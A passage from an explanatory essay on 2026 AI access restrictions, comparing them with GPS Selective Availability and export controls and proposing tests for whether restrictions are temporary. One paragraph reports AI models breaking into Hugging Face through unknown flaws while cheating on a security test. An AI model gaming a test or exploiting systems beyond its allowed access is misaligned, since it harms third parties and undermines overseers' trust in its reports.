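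AI models have no exact equivalent of differential GPS. A customer who suspects that an answer has been made worse can compare it with another model's, but this does not show what the better answer would have been. Porteous and Kaplan still liken Fable 5's safeguards to Selective Availability, because both make a service worse while leaving the full ability underneath, so someone who tricks the safeguards gets all of it. They contrast this approach with the encrypted military GPS code, which shut out everyone without a key and lasted much longer. They expect targeted denial to last longer for AI as well, with hosts checking who their customers are, watching how they use the model and refusing particular people.

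The developer also keeps the unrestricted model. The Pentagon kept the accurate GPS signal for itself, but it did not compete with Trimble to sell receivers. An AI developer may use its best model to build products that compete with those of its customers, or to train the next model.

Restrictions on customers do not prevent accidents at the developer. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI was not surprised that they could do this. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so limiting who could buy access would not have prevented it.

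Unlike the GPS satellites, model weights can be stolen by copying. AI also has many developers, whereas a single programme office ran GPS. Porteous and Kaplan count more than a dozen developers around the world that are not far behind the leaders.

Finally, the same AI model can write a poem, check a contract or attack a network. Supercomputers also had many uses, but the host of an AI model, unlike a supercomputer exporter, can try to block only the dangerous ones. This should allow narrower restrictions than a licence for a whole machine, but it works only as well as the safeguards. The June order did not try to block only dangerous uses, so it cut off harmless ones too.

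### Signs of a temporary or a lasting restriction

Some of the earlier restrictions were temporary security measures, while others gave whoever controlled the technology a lasting exclusive advantage. Such an advantage can be legitimate. The Pentagon never intended to share the encrypted GPS code with the public, and few people thought it should. But officials and companies have an interest in describing lasting restrictions as temporary, so it helps to look at what they do as well as what they say.

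The clearest sign that a restriction would be temporary was government funding for a replacement. The Pentagon, for example, had to develop local jamming while Selective Availability was still in force. Porteous and Kaplan complain that AI has no such arrangement. They say research into better controls, such as improved tests and ways to verify what people are doing with AI chips, proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project".

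Another sign was whether a restriction had an end date, or at least a required review. Under the 2020 satellite rule, temporary restrictions expire unless officials extend them. Planet withheld images indefinitely, with no required review. Another useful test is whether limits change when substitutes appear. The supercomputer limits did, though often late, while the limit on images of Israel took far longer to change.

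The AI restrictions of 2026 show some of both. Anthropic used its delay to let others repair software, and it released a public model of the same class after two months. The government ended its order within three weeks. But the government's framework for reviewing new models is secret, and the executive order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have a model before everyone else.

Even if each model is restricted only briefly, the restrictions can add up to a lasting advantage. The Stimson Center expected a widely available model with Mythos's abilities within a year, while Leicht expects most of the world to wait for each new model until its successor is already on the way. Both could be right. If a new model appears every few months and the same partners always get it first, they will always have a better model than everyone else, even though every ability eventually spreads.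 This may not matter much to a hospital that only needs to fix its old software, but it matters more to a company whose competitors are partners or a country whose adversary has the newest model.

The delay between partners' access and general release would help show whether the restrictions are about security. If it gets shorter as safeguards improve, they probably are. If it gets longer while competitors already sell equally capable models, or if partners mostly use the time to develop products instead of repairing systems, security is a less convincing explanation.
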